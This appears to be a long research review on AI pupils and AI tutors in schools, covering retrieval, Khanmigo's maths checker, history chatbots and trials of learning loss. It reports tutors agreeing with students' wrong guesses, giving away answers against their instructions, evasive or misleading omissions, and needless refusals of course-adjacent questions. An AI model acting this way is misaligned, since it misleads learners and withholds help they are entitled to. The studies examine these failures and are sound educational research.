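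Jin and colleagues' solution, AlgoBo, keeps a written record of what the pupil is supposed to know. After each exchange, GPT-4 extracts any new information from the last three messages and updates the record. It then selects the entries relevant to the conversation and composes a reply from those alone. If it finds none, AlgoBo says it isn't sure and asks for an explanation. The model still has all its knowledge but is instructed to answer only from the record.

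To test this, the researchers gave AlgoBo 27 multiple-choice questions about three algorithms. With an empty record, it got all of them wrong. The researchers then started it with a short, correct description of each algorithm and varied what came next.

| Conversation before the test | Right answers, of 27 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Irrelevant chat | 8 |
| False teaching | 14 |
| Correct teaching | 26 |

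AlgoBo ignored irrelevant chat and learned from correct teaching, as intended, but it also improved after false teaching. In one case, it inferred something true about binary search from faulty code. When false teaching followed correct teaching, its score stayed at 25, apparently because the model tended to keep true statements and drop false ones that conflicted with them.

This can mislead a student, who may take the pupil's progress as a sign of having taught it well. Betty would have reasoned from a false statement to a false answer. AlgoBo can partly correct bad teaching without any sign that it has done so, and the student then doesn't see the evidence of their own misunderstanding.

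Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, tried to remove the knowledge itself. They retrained a small open model, Mistral-7B, to favour plausible wrong answers to selected Python questions. When they used at least 40% of the available questions for this retraining, the model's accuracy on other questions about the same topics fell from around 85% to below 50%. Retraining it on explanations from another language model then restored part of what it had lost. No human taught this pupil, and the researchers leave a full comparison with prompted pupils to future work. Retraining a model during a lesson would be far more cumbersome than editing AlgoBo's record.

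### The student data paradox

Developers could also make an AI pupil more realistic by training a model on what students say, including their mistakes. In *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model* (2024), Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk showed that this can make the model less accurate. They trained versions of Vicuna, an open model, on 648 tutoring conversations about college biology to produce the student's side.

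The smaller version's score on ARC, a test of school science questions, fell from 53.2% to 40.6%. Training the same model on the tutor's side of the conversations lowered the score only to 52.1%, so the damage came from imitating students rather than from extra training. Sonkar and colleagues call this the student data paradox, because a tutor needs to understand students' mistakes but becomes less reliable when it learns to reproduce them. When they put markers around the student's replies during training to signal possible errors, the score recovered only to 45.5%.

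The harm was uneven. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, hardly changed. Both versions of Vicuna were small and are now old, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about current models.

A less accurate model may be acceptable as a pupil but would be dangerous as a tutor, so it seems sensible to use a separate model for each role. Sonkar and colleagues object that students' misconceptions contradict one another. One student solves *Ax* = *B* as *A*/*B* and another as *B* − *A*, so a single consistent student model cannot represent both, and developers might need many models. This is a serious obstacle to simulating a whole school, but a smaller one for a lesson that needs only one pupil with a few chosen misconceptions.

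### Does the pupil need to be a good learner?

An AI pupil that learns badly might bore the student teaching it or seem not worth the effort. Månsson and Haake of Lund University tested this in *Teaching without learning* with 94 Swedish students in grades 5 and 6, who taught history to a "time elf" called Timy. One version of Timy knew only the facts it had met most recently. The other gradually became more certain of facts and behaved accordingly.

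The choice of version made no significant difference to how intelligent the children thought Timy was, to how much they learned, or to the protégé effect as measured by a questionnaire. But children who thought Timy more intelligent also reported a stronger protégé effect, with a correlation of 0.64. Månsson and Haake caution that both answers might reflect how much a child liked Timy or the whole exercise. The protégé effect did not correlate with scores on the knowledge test, so they question whether their measures were sound. Developers who improve how an AI pupil learns may therefore find that students don't notice.

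The fifth-graders in Nashville wanted Betty to react to what they taught her and to ask questions. AlgoBo is designed to ask a "why" or "how" question every third message. In a trial with 40 adults, Jin and colleagues compared a version that included these questions and advice on teaching with a version that had neither. While participants were helping AlgoBo solve problems, 8.4% of the messages in the full version went beyond restating known material, compared with 3.5% in the plain version. The researchers did not test whether participants knew more afterwards.

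### Trials of pupils built on language models

The children who taught Betty in these studies were about 10 to 14 years old. The trials of language-model pupils described here all involved university students or other adults, who know more than children and are probably better at noticing when a pupil is wrong.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-by-teaching with ChatGPT*, recruited 41 students with some programming skill. After watching instructional videos, 20 of them taught ChatGPT to solve a chess puzzle in code, while the other 21 wrote the code themselves. Teaching improved the students' knowledge and their ability to write clear, logical programs, but did little for their ability to correct errors. The researchers had hoped students would correct ChatGPT's mistakes, but it mostly wrote correct code. The study also can't separate the effect of teaching from the effect of having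 an AI write the code, because only the students who taught had that help.

*Learning by Teaching* (2025) describes a computer science course in which students taught language models in four assignments. The students scored higher on assignments and projects than earlier classes had, but not significantly higher on exams. The researchers think four assignments were too few to affect exam results. The comparison with earlier years also cannot rule out that the students did better on coursework because they had better AI tools to help with it.

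In *Empowering Vocabulary Learning Through Teaching AI* (Uchida, Ishimaru and colleagues, 2026), ten university students learned English words with and without a GPT-4o pupil that asked them to explain their corrections. They tended to remember more of the words they had taught, both three and seven days later. One student, who found the pupil stressful, scored up to 60 percentage points lower with it than without it. Several complained that its questions were so repetitive that they could predict the next one. Ten people are too few to show how often teaching an AI pupil would help or harm.

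Arun and colleagues compared the roles directly by having 36 computer science students in Canada teach GPT-4o about one topic and then be tutored by it on another. The students wrote about twice as many words when teaching. Their quiz scores did not differ between the topics, but about half of them got full marks on each, so the quiz could hardly have detected a difference.

The students also showed less intellectual humility as teachers. About 10% of their messages admitted a gap in their understanding or showed openness to correction, compared with 24% when they were being tutored. Arun and colleagues suggest that people find it more acceptable to be unsure when they are the learner. If so, the teaching role, which encourages students to check the AI, may also make them less likely to question themselves. This matters most when the AI pupil's mistakes came from the student who taught it.

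Students who said they trusted AI tended to prefer the AI tutor to the AI pupil. The correlation was modest (0.33, among 31 students) and could be due to chance. If it is real, the students most likely to believe an AI's mistakes would also be the least likely to choose to teach the AI pupil, which requires them to look for mistakes.

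## Choosing what the AI knows

A language model playing a pupil can usually answer more than a real pupil could, so designers try to limit what it reveals. A model used as a tutor has a fair amount of information about nearly every school subject but none about the particular course, such as which method the teacher showed the class, which symbols the textbook uses or where the syllabus stops. Designers fill this gap through curation, which means deciding what material and instructions the AI draws on, and what it leaves out or refuses. Curation affects both how often the tutor is wrong and what students learn when it is right.

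### Ways to shape a tutor's answers

The most direct way to choose what an AI tutor knows is to put the information in its prompt. *Chatbots for Dialogic Feedback during Self-Study* (Neagu, Johnson and Nelson, 2025) describes a chatbot for second-year mechanical engineering students at a British university. Its prompt included the exercise, a step-by-step worked solution, the student's earlier attempts and the feedback on them. Students did not have to explain what they were working on, and in 49 of 65 conversations they referred directly to this material, with requests such as "can you explain part a".

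Giving the chatbot a worked solution helps keep it accurate, but also makes it easier for the chatbot to reveal too much too early. Students also lose some practice in putting their difficulty into words. Neagu and colleagues had no comparison group without the supplied material, so their pilot cannot show whether students gained more than they lost. They still recommend supplying it, because students who must provide the context themselves often paste in the whole question.

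Teachers or another AI model can write the solutions and hints that an AI tutor refers to. Teachers wrote the hints for one large trial in Turkish schools. Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education non-profit Khan Academy, uses a reasoning model called o3-mini when a student brings in a maths problem from elsewhere. That model writes a solution and a set of hints for the tutor, according to Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026), in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*.

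Retrieval is more practical when a course has hundreds of pages of material, because the prompt needs only the passages that match the question. *Tutor, Not Solver* (2026) describes a university assistant called PeteChat that works this way. Retrieval steers answers towards the course material, but the model can still fall back on its other knowledge.

A designer can also add a program that does the calculations, or change the model itself by training it further on examples of good teaching, which is called fine-tuning. Google tried fine-tuning for education, but according to Neagu and colleagues, its LearnLM team later found that it could not meet the varied demands of teaching and recommended working on prompts. Prompts also suit schools because teachers can read and edit them. Designers often combine methods. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) cites a robotics tutor that used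 prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning and kept to good teaching practice better than the unmodified model, although this result cannot show which of the three helped.

Finally, the designer can have the tutor refuse questions outside the course, or send the student to a teacher.

### One question, followed through retrieval

Suppose a 14-year-old asks a biology tutor, "Do plants need oxygen at night?" Before the lesson, the software has split the course textbook into passages and turned each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts about similar things get similar lists. The software now does the same to the question and compares it with every passage, often by cosine similarity:

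similarity = (**q** · **p**) / (|**q**| |**p**|)

Here **q** is the list for the question and **p** is the list for a passage. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of each list's magnitude. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they are largely unrelated. The software adds the highest-scoring passages to the prompt, which the model uses to write its reply.

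The passage the student needs explains that plant cells use oxygen day and night to release energy from sugar. The process can fail in three places.

| What goes wrong | What the student might read |
|---|---|
| The passage is missing, because the teacher uploaded only the chapter on photosynthesis | "That isn't in your course material", or an answer from the model's general knowledge |
| The software finds the wrong passage, one on how plants make oxygen in daylight | "Plants give out oxygen by day and stop at night" |
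| The model ignores the right passage | "Plants only respire at night" |

In the first case, a refusal is at least honest. An answer from general knowledge may well be correct, but the student can't tell that it didn't come from the textbook unless the tutor says so. The second reply is true but misleading, because a student could easily conclude from it that plants don't use oxygen. The third repeats a common misconception that probably appears many times in the model's training text.

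The risk of failure grows with each step. In a made-up example, if the collection contains the right passage for 95% of questions, the software finds it 90% of the time and the model follows it 95% of the time, then only about 81% of replies rest on the right passage (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95). The tutor's accuracy could be higher, since a good model often answers correctly without the passage.

Developers commonly test such systems for faithfulness, one of four measures in a set called RAGAS. As *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* describes it, a language model breaks the reply into separate claims and checks each against the retrieved passages. If the passages support four claims out of five, the reply scores 0.8. This test should catch the third failure but will miss the second, because the reply about daylight agrees with the passage the software found. A reply can therefore score high on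 faithfulness and still be wrong or fail to answer the question.

It also depends on the passages being correct. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) notes that the quality of the material supplied directly affects how accurate and relevant the replies are. A mistake in the lecture notes will reach every student who asks about that topic, much as a faulty rule would in an older tutoring system.

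### The maths checker behind Khanmigo

Retrieval helps little with arithmetic, because no textbook contains the line of working that a student has just typed. Older models were also worse at tutoring than at solving problems. *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, on college algebra problems. The models got 85.5% of the final answers right. When people posed as students and asked for help, only 56.6% of the 150 conversations were free of errors, though 90% showed good teaching. Those models are now out of date, and GPT-4o, the best of them at final answers, already got 97.3% right. The gap between solving and tutoring is the reason to check the conversation as well as the answer.

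Khanmigo does this with a program called the Math Agent. When a student sends a message during a maths exercise, the system first screens it for inappropriate content. The Math Agent then checks the maths, and can run calculations and algebra in the programming language Python. The system adds its findings to the tutor's prompt before the tutor replies. For example, if a student turns 2(*x* + 3) = 10 into 2*x* + 3 = 10, the program can expand the bracket and report that the left side should be 2*x* + 6.

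The algebra is exact, but the Math Agent uses a language model to interpret what the student meant and write the code, and it can get either wrong. The tutor can also misuse a correct report, just as it can fail to use a correct passage.

To find out how many errors get through, Khan Academy uses a second language model to check the tutor's messages afterwards. It checks for false maths, correct student work that the tutor rejected, and student mistakes that the tutor accepted. Measured against human experts, the second model misses 41% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct messages.

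Suppose 1,000 messages contain 20 errors. The judge would catch about 12 of them and miss eight, and it would also flag 49 of the 980 correct messages. It would report an error rate of 6.1%, about three times the true rate of 2%. Udeshi and colleagues adjust their results for the judge's known mistakes, and a simple version of such an adjustment is

true share = (flagged share − 0.05) / (0.59 − 0.05)

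which brings 6.1% back to 2%. This repairs the average, as long as the 41% and the 5% are themselves about right. It cannot tell a teacher which eight students read an error that nobody noticed. Udeshi and colleagues plan to improve the judge with more examples labelled by people.

### How extra guidance crowded out the teaching

The Math Agent used to send the tutor a verdict on the maths along with a section of guidance, which could be long. Khan Academy suspected that newer models no longer needed this guidance, and ran a live trial in which the Math Agent's instructions focused only on the student's steps and on keeping the tutor's own maths correct.

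| Measure | Change after trimming the guidance |
|---|---|
| Tutor gives away the final answer before the student submits one | −85.5% (± 5.6) |
| Students' cognitive engagement | −18.1% (± 7.5) |
| Turns per conversation | +7.7% (± 2.3) |
| Wait before the reply begins | −7.9% (± 0.6) |

Udeshi and colleagues believe that the guidance was influencing the tutor too much and "diluting" its main instructions. This is plausible because a model receives its rules and reference material as one stretch of text, and a long passage setting out the next steps may outweigh a short rule against revealing them. Khanmigo's prompt also contains the correct answer to the exercise, so trimming the guidance probably did not work simply by hiding the answer.

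The fall in cognitive engagement is harder to interpret. The measure separates students who explain, infer and discuss from those who just ask for the answer. Udeshi and colleagues attribute the drop to students asking for answers more often once the tutor stopped handing them over. The trial cannot rule out another explanation, that the old guidance helped the tutor ask better questions. Khan Academy's main measure of success, whether students get the next question right without help, is not among the significant changes. So the tutor now follows its instructions much better, but there is no evidence from the trial that students learned more from it.

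Adding text to the prompt can also help. In another trial, Khan Academy told the tutor how well each student had mastered the skill and asked it to tailor its teaching, and the tutor gave away 55% fewer answers. In a third, the prompt listed the prerequisite skills the student was weak on and instructed the tutor to review them and show a worked example. Students then got the next question right 2.7% more often (± 2.5). These additions described the student, whereas the Math Agent's guidance was a second set of teaching advice that could conflict with the first.

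The same risk exists with retrieval, though this trial did not test it. Textbook passages mostly explain and work through examples, so a tutor with three pages of them in its prompt could start explaining when instructed to ask questions.

These numbers should be read with caution. Khan Academy was testing its own product, and ran more than 40 experiments in five months. Even if 40 changes had no effect, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about two "significant" results on any given measure. One improvement that Udeshi and colleagues list, 3.4% with a margin of error of 3.8, is compatible with no effect. The trimming results are far too large to be explained by chance, but they may not last. Students soon found new ways to coax answers out of Khanmigo, and part of the gain from each such change disappeared. Changing the model can also matter as much as changing the prompt. Switching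 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, with no other change, cut given-away answers by 97%.

### Course-grounded and open chatbots compared

A school deciding whether to pay for a tutor built on its own material will want to know how much better it is than an ordinary chatbot. The answer is different for accuracy, learning and trust, and none of the three answers is very satisfying.

*Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026) cites a retrieval chatbot for a university databases course that was 88% accurate when judged against the course content. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the same model scores using only its general knowledge. A strong current model would probably do well on introductory databases without any course notes. As models improve, the case for retrieval in common school subjects rests less on preventing false statements and more on matching the course. For example,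 a correct physics answer can still confuse a student whose teacher uses the opposite sign convention.

The closest comparison for learning is a Hong Kong study, *Comparing the Impact of Pedagogy-Informed Custom and General-Purpose GAI Chatbots* (Su, Zhang and Feng, 2026), in which 48 girls aged 11 to 14 solved two science problems, such as whether a full tank would overflow if someone added a diamond. Each girl used a custom chatbot for one problem and a general one for the other. Both chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and looked the same, but the custom one retrieved passages from the girls' science textbooks and was prompted to ask guiding questions instead of giving answers.

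The girls interacted more with the custom chatbot (21 times on average, compared with 12 for the general chatbot) and in more varied ways. They mostly followed its steps, and some revised their solutions after its feedback. With the general chatbot, many pasted in the task or asked for a translation. The custom chatbot already provided a translation, so the difference in translation requests doesn't show how hard they were thinking.

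Solutions produced with the custom chatbot were not significantly better, scoring 3.3 out of 6 compared with 2.9 for the general one. The difference is a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, and a study of this size could easily miss a real effect that small. Su and colleagues add that the general chatbot could produce a nearly complete solution for a student to copy, so students who used it may have understood less than their scores suggest. The study did not check this with a later test without a chatbot. It also cannot isolate the effect of the textbook passages, because the custom chatbot combined them with guiding questions.

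*Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (2026) cites one retrieval chatbot, in a materials science course, that improved students' learning and not just their opinion of it. More randomised evidence supports open chatbots. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews several trials in which students later took a test on their own. Medical students at Jinan University in China who revised orthopaedics with ChatGPT-4 for a week scored 0.40 SD above those who used ordinary internet resources, and dental students in Cyprus who used ChatGPT for an assignment scored 0.52 SD above those who searched the literature. But these trials compared ChatGPT with no AI, and the students were adults.

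There is therefore little evidence that grounding a chatbot in course material helps students learn, and hardly any for school pupils. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against assuming that chatbots have the benefits researchers found for earlier intelligent tutoring systems. It also cites a classic experiment in which rereading a text gave better results immediately, but practising recalling it gave better results later. A useful trial would give two groups the same model and teaching instructions, switch on retrieval from the course material for only one group, and test everyone some weeks later without help.

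The evidence on trust also lacks a direct comparison between assistants limited to chosen sources and open chatbots. In *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge*, biochemistry students at the University of Pennsylvania rated ChemTAsk, which answers from lecture notes and research papers, accurate, helpful and faster than teaching assistants, but they did not rate an open chatbot. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) studied university students' trust in an open chatbot in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*. Overall trust correlated most strongly with confidence in ChatGPT's ability to give references, despite its known inaccuracies. If a reputation for good sources raises trust, a label such as "based on your course" could raise it too, even when the software has found the wrong passage.

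### What true answers can leave out

The biology tutor's reply about daylight was accidentally misleading because it left something out. When the subject is history, designers often choose what the AI leaves out, sometimes without realising it.

In January 2025, the historian Henrik Schönemann tested an Anne Frank chatbot on SchoolAI, an American platform for schools. When he asked who was responsible for her death, the bot suggested learning from the past "instead of focusing on blame", and asked how history could help build a more tolerant world. Wilkins reports in *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank* that Schönemann called the bot "a kind of grave-robbing" and objected that it violated every premise of Holocaust education.

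SchoolAI's reply, *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025), is unusually informative about the cause. The company found nothing in its prompts that directly minimised the Holocaust, but the prompts told the bot to be brief, stay in character and keep to the theme of a lesson. When asked who killed Anne Frank, the bot replied that she had died of illness in a concentration camp, then moved on to building a better future. She did die of illness, at Bergen-Belsen, but a child could have read the answer without learning that the Nazis had put her there.

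SchoolAI changed its prompts so that historical characters answer hard questions directly and add a note outside the role. The Anne Frank character's new reply mentions Bergen-Belsen, and the note mentions the Nazi regime. But the character still says only that her family "were discovered and deported", without saying by whom, and adds that she believed in the goodness of people despite the tragedy. That belief comes from her diary, which ends shortly before her arrest. By having the character express it as if looking back after her death, the designers attribute to her a judgment of the camps that the diary can't support.

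A filter can distort a character too. In 2023, users of a consumer app called Historical Figures could talk to a simulated Heinrich Himmler, who apologised for his part in the Holocaust. NDTV's *AI app faces backlash* quotes the developer, Sidhant Chadda, as saying that the app omitted any response it detected to be racist, sexist or hateful. This rule is sensible for most chatbots, but it removes the beliefs that a student would need to know about when studying Himmler.

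Teachers have reasonable grounds for using these characters. SchoolAI reports that history teachers found them "mostly accurate" and good for engaging students, though they wanted more detail and direct citations. In a Boston classroom in 2023, 16- and 17-year-olds questioned Genghis Khan and Confucius about Asian economies, and one student said in GBH's *How one teacher uses artificial intelligence in his Boston classroom* (2023) that they could "get a better answer than what the textbooks would give you". That enthusiasm is useful but a bit worrying, because students can at least see whose account a textbook follows. The chatbot gives only Genghis Khan's side of the Mongol conquests, in words he never said, and a merchant in a city he destroyed would have described them differently.

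To have a chance of noticing what a chatbot's historical character left out, students need to read other sources, such as a diary or a letter, as well as chat with it. Education Week (2025) describes a teacher, Brown, whose students use a chatbot to help research a historical figure for a "wax museum" project but, Brown said, "still have to do the research."

### When a government picks the model

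On 11 December 2025, xAI (2025) announced that it would bring its model, Grok, to more than 5,000 public schools in El Salvador over two years. The company, which Elon Musk founded, promised over a million students "curriculum-aligned tutoring" that adapts to each of them, and called the programme the first of its kind to cover a whole country.

Critics pointed to Grok's record. Newsday noted that earlier in the year, xAI had said it was removing "inappropriate posts" by Grok that appeared to include antisemitic comments praising Adolf Hitler. *El Salvador to use Elon Musk's Grok in public education* added that France was investigating Grok over alleged Holocaust denial, and that President Nayib Bukele's own education reform bans "inclusive language". In an opinion article in *El Salvador*, Jouli (2026) attacks the programme as education under the rules of a new financial and technological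 aristocracy. These objections are about the company, the government and what Grok wrote elsewhere, and do not show that the tutor has told a Salvadoran pupil anything false or slanted.

Musk responded at the time of the posts that Grok was improving, and the agreement with El Salvador promises a focus on safety and local contexts. By September 2026 the programme no longer depended on one company. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) reports that two other developers, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, were working on the tools.

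The government also had results from PISA for Schools, a version of the international PISA test. In June 2026, 1,198 students from 171 pilot schools took it and scored about the same as the German and Swedish averages. The World Bank cautioned that these results do not describe the national school system (Minero, 2026, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*). Bukele agreed, explaining that the pilot took in schools with adequate buildings, internet access and willing communities, and that the AI tutors came with better infrastructure, teacher training and other support (Carranza, 2026, *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*).

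The results are therefore weak evidence for AI tutoring. They are even weaker evidence for Grok, because the pilot had run for a little over a year and so seems to have started before the agreement with xAI. The test covered reading, maths and science, so it would not have revealed a slanted account of history. The programme has since grown to more than 1,000 schools.

In Israel, the objections came from the opposite political side. According to All Israel News, a group of critics asked the education minister to remove the "progressive agenda" of Q, a school chatbot, and to offer an alternative to families who did not want their children using it. The ministry denied that Q directs opinions or filters information in a biased way. It blamed early "glitches" and said the messages that prompted the complaint no longer appeared.

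They may have been only glitches. When a ministry revises a textbook, anyone can compare the two editions, but once a chatbot's messages stop appearing, parents have little evidence to confirm or rule out bias.

### Narrow or broad knowledge

A tutor with narrow knowledge should make fewer errors of some kinds, and it fits the syllabus better. It usually will not teach a method that the exam forbids. Beginners probably gain the most, since they are the least able to spot an answer meant for a different course.

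A tutor restricted to a collection of course material will leave some questions unanswered. *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* cites a study of a retrieval chatbot in an online programming course, where students who already knew more asked it more advanced questions. If that holds elsewhere, a narrow tutor will most often turn away the students who know the most. Refusals can also mislead students. One who asks a biology tutor about contraception and reads "I can't discuss that" may conclude that the question was improper, when the chapter just wasn't in the collection. A much better refusal would be "Your course material doesn't cover this, but your teacher or the school nurse can help."

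One compromise is to let the tutor go beyond the course material if it labels the answers that do. The tutor still follows the syllabus, but can answer most of the questions that the course material doesn't cover. This relies on the model to label its own answers correctly, the same weakness that led to the third retrieval failure, so developers would have to test the labels as well as the answers.

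The range of sources a tutor needs also depends on the subject. One good textbook is enough for expanding brackets, because other textbooks agree with it. On the causes of a war, a tutor that relies on a single book gives students one historian's view while seeming neutral. A history tutor needs several accounts that disagree, and instructions to say whose account it is giving. Adding sources is not enough by itself, because the software may still retrieve passages from only one of them.

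### Who chooses, and what students can see

Several parties choose what an AI tutor knows, and they seldom see one another's choices. The company that trains the model decides what goes into it and what it refuses. The platform adds a prompt, and the teacher may add course material and further instructions. The problem with the Anne Frank bot was in the platform's prompt, which came from SchoolAI's own collection. A teacher could have launched the bot in class without reading the instruction to stay in character.

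It makes sense for the people already responsible for the curriculum to choose the AI's material too. For a single course, that is the teacher, who knows what the class has covered. For contested history, more than one person should choose, preferably including someone who will notice what is missing. Companies are better placed to maintain and test the software, though a school can take over part of that role. The university behind PeteChat runs its assistant on its own computers, mainly for privacy and trust, which also makes it harder for an outside company to change the model without anyone at the university knowing.

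None of this works if platforms keep their choices secret. A platform could publish the prompt, the list of sources and a dated record of changes. Khan Academy has already published the prompts for its judges, and SchoolAI promised to share more of its prompting and the reasons behind it. Khanmigo's students found ways around the rules anyway, which weakens any objection from companies that students would use a published prompt to do so.

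Students need something simpler, such as the retrieved passage shown next to the reply. The trials of citations found that few people open a link, but a student may well glance at a paragraph already on the screen. With the plant question, an attentive student could then notice that the passage is about daylight when the question was about the night. Showing the passage would not have helped with Anne Frank, because no passage can show what the prompt told the bot to skip. To find those omissions, someone who knows the history has to test the bot with awkward questions before students use it.

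## Tutors that give away answers or agree with mistakes

A tutor can draw on the right material, make no errors and still leave a student worse off. Suppose a student stuck on 2(x + 3) = 10 types "answer?" and gets x = 2, with the working underneath. The reply is correct, but the student hasn't had to recall what the bracket means, try a step or find out that a wrong answer such as 3.5 doesn't work. Students remember a method largely through that effort. Following a worked solution also feels much like understanding it, so the student may move on believing they could solve the next problem alone.

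When a student practices with an AI tutor, the score measures what the two can do together, so the loss in learning appears only when the student works without help. A tutor that agrees with a wrong answer also spares the student the effort of rethinking it.

### Better practice scores, lower exam scores

The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025). The paper studied nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 in mathematics classes at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades.

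Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes had just their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT-4 in a plain chat window, with a prompt to help with the problem. The rest had GPT-4 with a longer prompt containing teachers' solutions, lists of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the full solution. The table combines the first group's average scores with the effects estimated in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

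| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42.1% (48% higher) | 26.7% (17% lower) |
| GPT-4 limited to hints | 64.5% (127% higher) | 31.7% (no clear difference) |

The 17% is a relative figure; students with plain GPT-4 scored 5.4 percentage points lower in the exam, or about 0.2 SD. The practice scores were even more misleading for the group with hints, which did more than twice as well as the textbook group in practice but no better in the exam. Students with plain GPT-4 did not think they had learned less, and those with hints thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

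GPT-4 was also often wrong. When the researchers asked its plain version "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right 51% of the time. It used a faulty method in 42% of its answers and made an arithmetic error in 8%. The lower exam scores could therefore have come from students learning its mistakes as well as from students putting in less effort.

Bastani and colleagues think skipped effort was the main cause of the exam loss. Students with plain GPT-4 mostly just asked for the answer. They did not do detectably worse on exam problems that matched practice problems where GPT-4 often used a faulty method, though they might have if they had learned that method. But GPT-4's errors may still have contributed. For problems that GPT-4 always got right, the estimated exam loss was smaller, at 3.5 points, and could be due to chance.

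A later experiment removed the errors by giving a GPT-5 assistant the solution to each problem. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave American adults fraction problems online, some with the assistant and some without. After 11 problems, the assistant disappeared without warning and everyone tried three more alone. Of the 585 people in the analysis, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. After about ten minutes of help, the difference was 0.19 SD, close to the loss in Turkey.

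The gap was wider in an earlier version of the experiment, 57% compared with 73%. But that version excluded people who solved too few of the practice problems, and weak participants could meet this requirement with the assistant's help, which probably exaggerated the gap. Assistant users also skipped more of the final problems, 20% compared with 11%, which Liu and colleagues see as a loss of persistence. In the improved version, the difference in skipping was 10% compared with 7% and could be due to chance, so the evidence that people gave up more easily is weaker than the evidence that they solved fewer problems. Participants also received the same pay whether they were right or wrong, so they had less reason to persist than a student facing an exam.

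Most people with the assistant (61%) said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, so these results do not establish that hints are harmless and answers are harmful. The 37 people who said they had ignored it solved 89%. Ignoring an assistant is unlikely to teach fractions better than not having one, so these people were probably more able or more determined to begin with, although the groups did not differ significantly on a short test beforehand. Similar differences could explain some of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

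### An ordinary chatbot that helped

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports the opposite result for a chatbot without a tutoring prompt. In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. They let about half of the students use AI and gave them a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. The others could use the web and the library. All of them then took a short test without help, and a longer one a week later.

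Students with access to AI scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test and 0.21 SD higher on a second test a week later. The first figure may be too high, because these students were more likely to break the rules during that test. Leaving out everyone who admitted breaking the rules lowers the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, but the gain on that test was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

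The results may differ partly because the tasks did. In Turkey, students were learning to carry out a method, so copying an answer meant skipping the whole exercise. Students at Middlebury were learning facts and ideas, and they could learn these by reading a chatbot's explanation of a topic such as gene editing. GPT-4o was probably also right more often about the Middlebury topics than the 2023 model was about the problems used in Turkey.

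The Middlebury students were older, about 20 on average, and had good grades at a selective college. Of those with access to the chatbot, about 56% asked it to explain a concept and 29% asked it to draft text, whereas the Turkish students with plain GPT-4 mostly asked for answers.

The time limit may matter most when applying these results to ordinary homework. Students at Middlebury had little else to do during the 35 minutes, and most used all of the time. Those with AI spent a smaller share of it writing and a larger share reading and searching. At home, students could spend the time they save on something else. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which the AI users who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI got the same scores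 as those students.

At Middlebury, students who had the AI do the writing seemed to lose their gains within a week. Their essays scored 1.5 standard deviations (SD) above the control group's right after the session, but 0.14 SD below a week later, when they wrote alone. Their test scores went from 0.29 SD above the control group's to 0.24 SD below over the same week. Students who used the AI mostly for explanations, and didn't have it write for them, were still 0.24 SD ahead on the test.

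This fits the idea of skipped effort, but the evidence is weak. Students chose how to use the AI, and only 9% of those who used it (six or seven people) left all of the work to it, so their later test scores could easily be due to chance. The comparison between everyone with access and everyone without it is much stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned access at random.

A loss like the one in Turkey also does not seem typical. Contractor and Reyes looked at 14 other studies, many of them testing customised tutors, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on later tests without AI.

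### When a student's guess changes the answer

Mentioning an answer to an AI can change what it says, even when a student does what most teachers would recommend and tries the problem before asking the AI to check the result. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested five OpenAI models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question was asked alone and then with a student's remark, which might suggest the right answer or a wrong one. For a question about what to call the tendency for migration to decrease with distance, the remark might be "Is it distance decay?" (right) or "Is it push factors?" (wrong).

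The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, answered 68% of the questions correctly when the student didn't suggest an answer. A wrong suggestion lowered its accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and a right one raised it by about as much. So a student who already had the right answer could get a correct reply up to 83% of the time, while one who had the wrong answer might get a correct reply only 53% of the time.

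Suggestions swayed larger models much less. For GPT-4o, the total gap between right and wrong suggestions was about 8 points. GPT-4.1 was more easily swayed than GPT-4o, even though it is newer.

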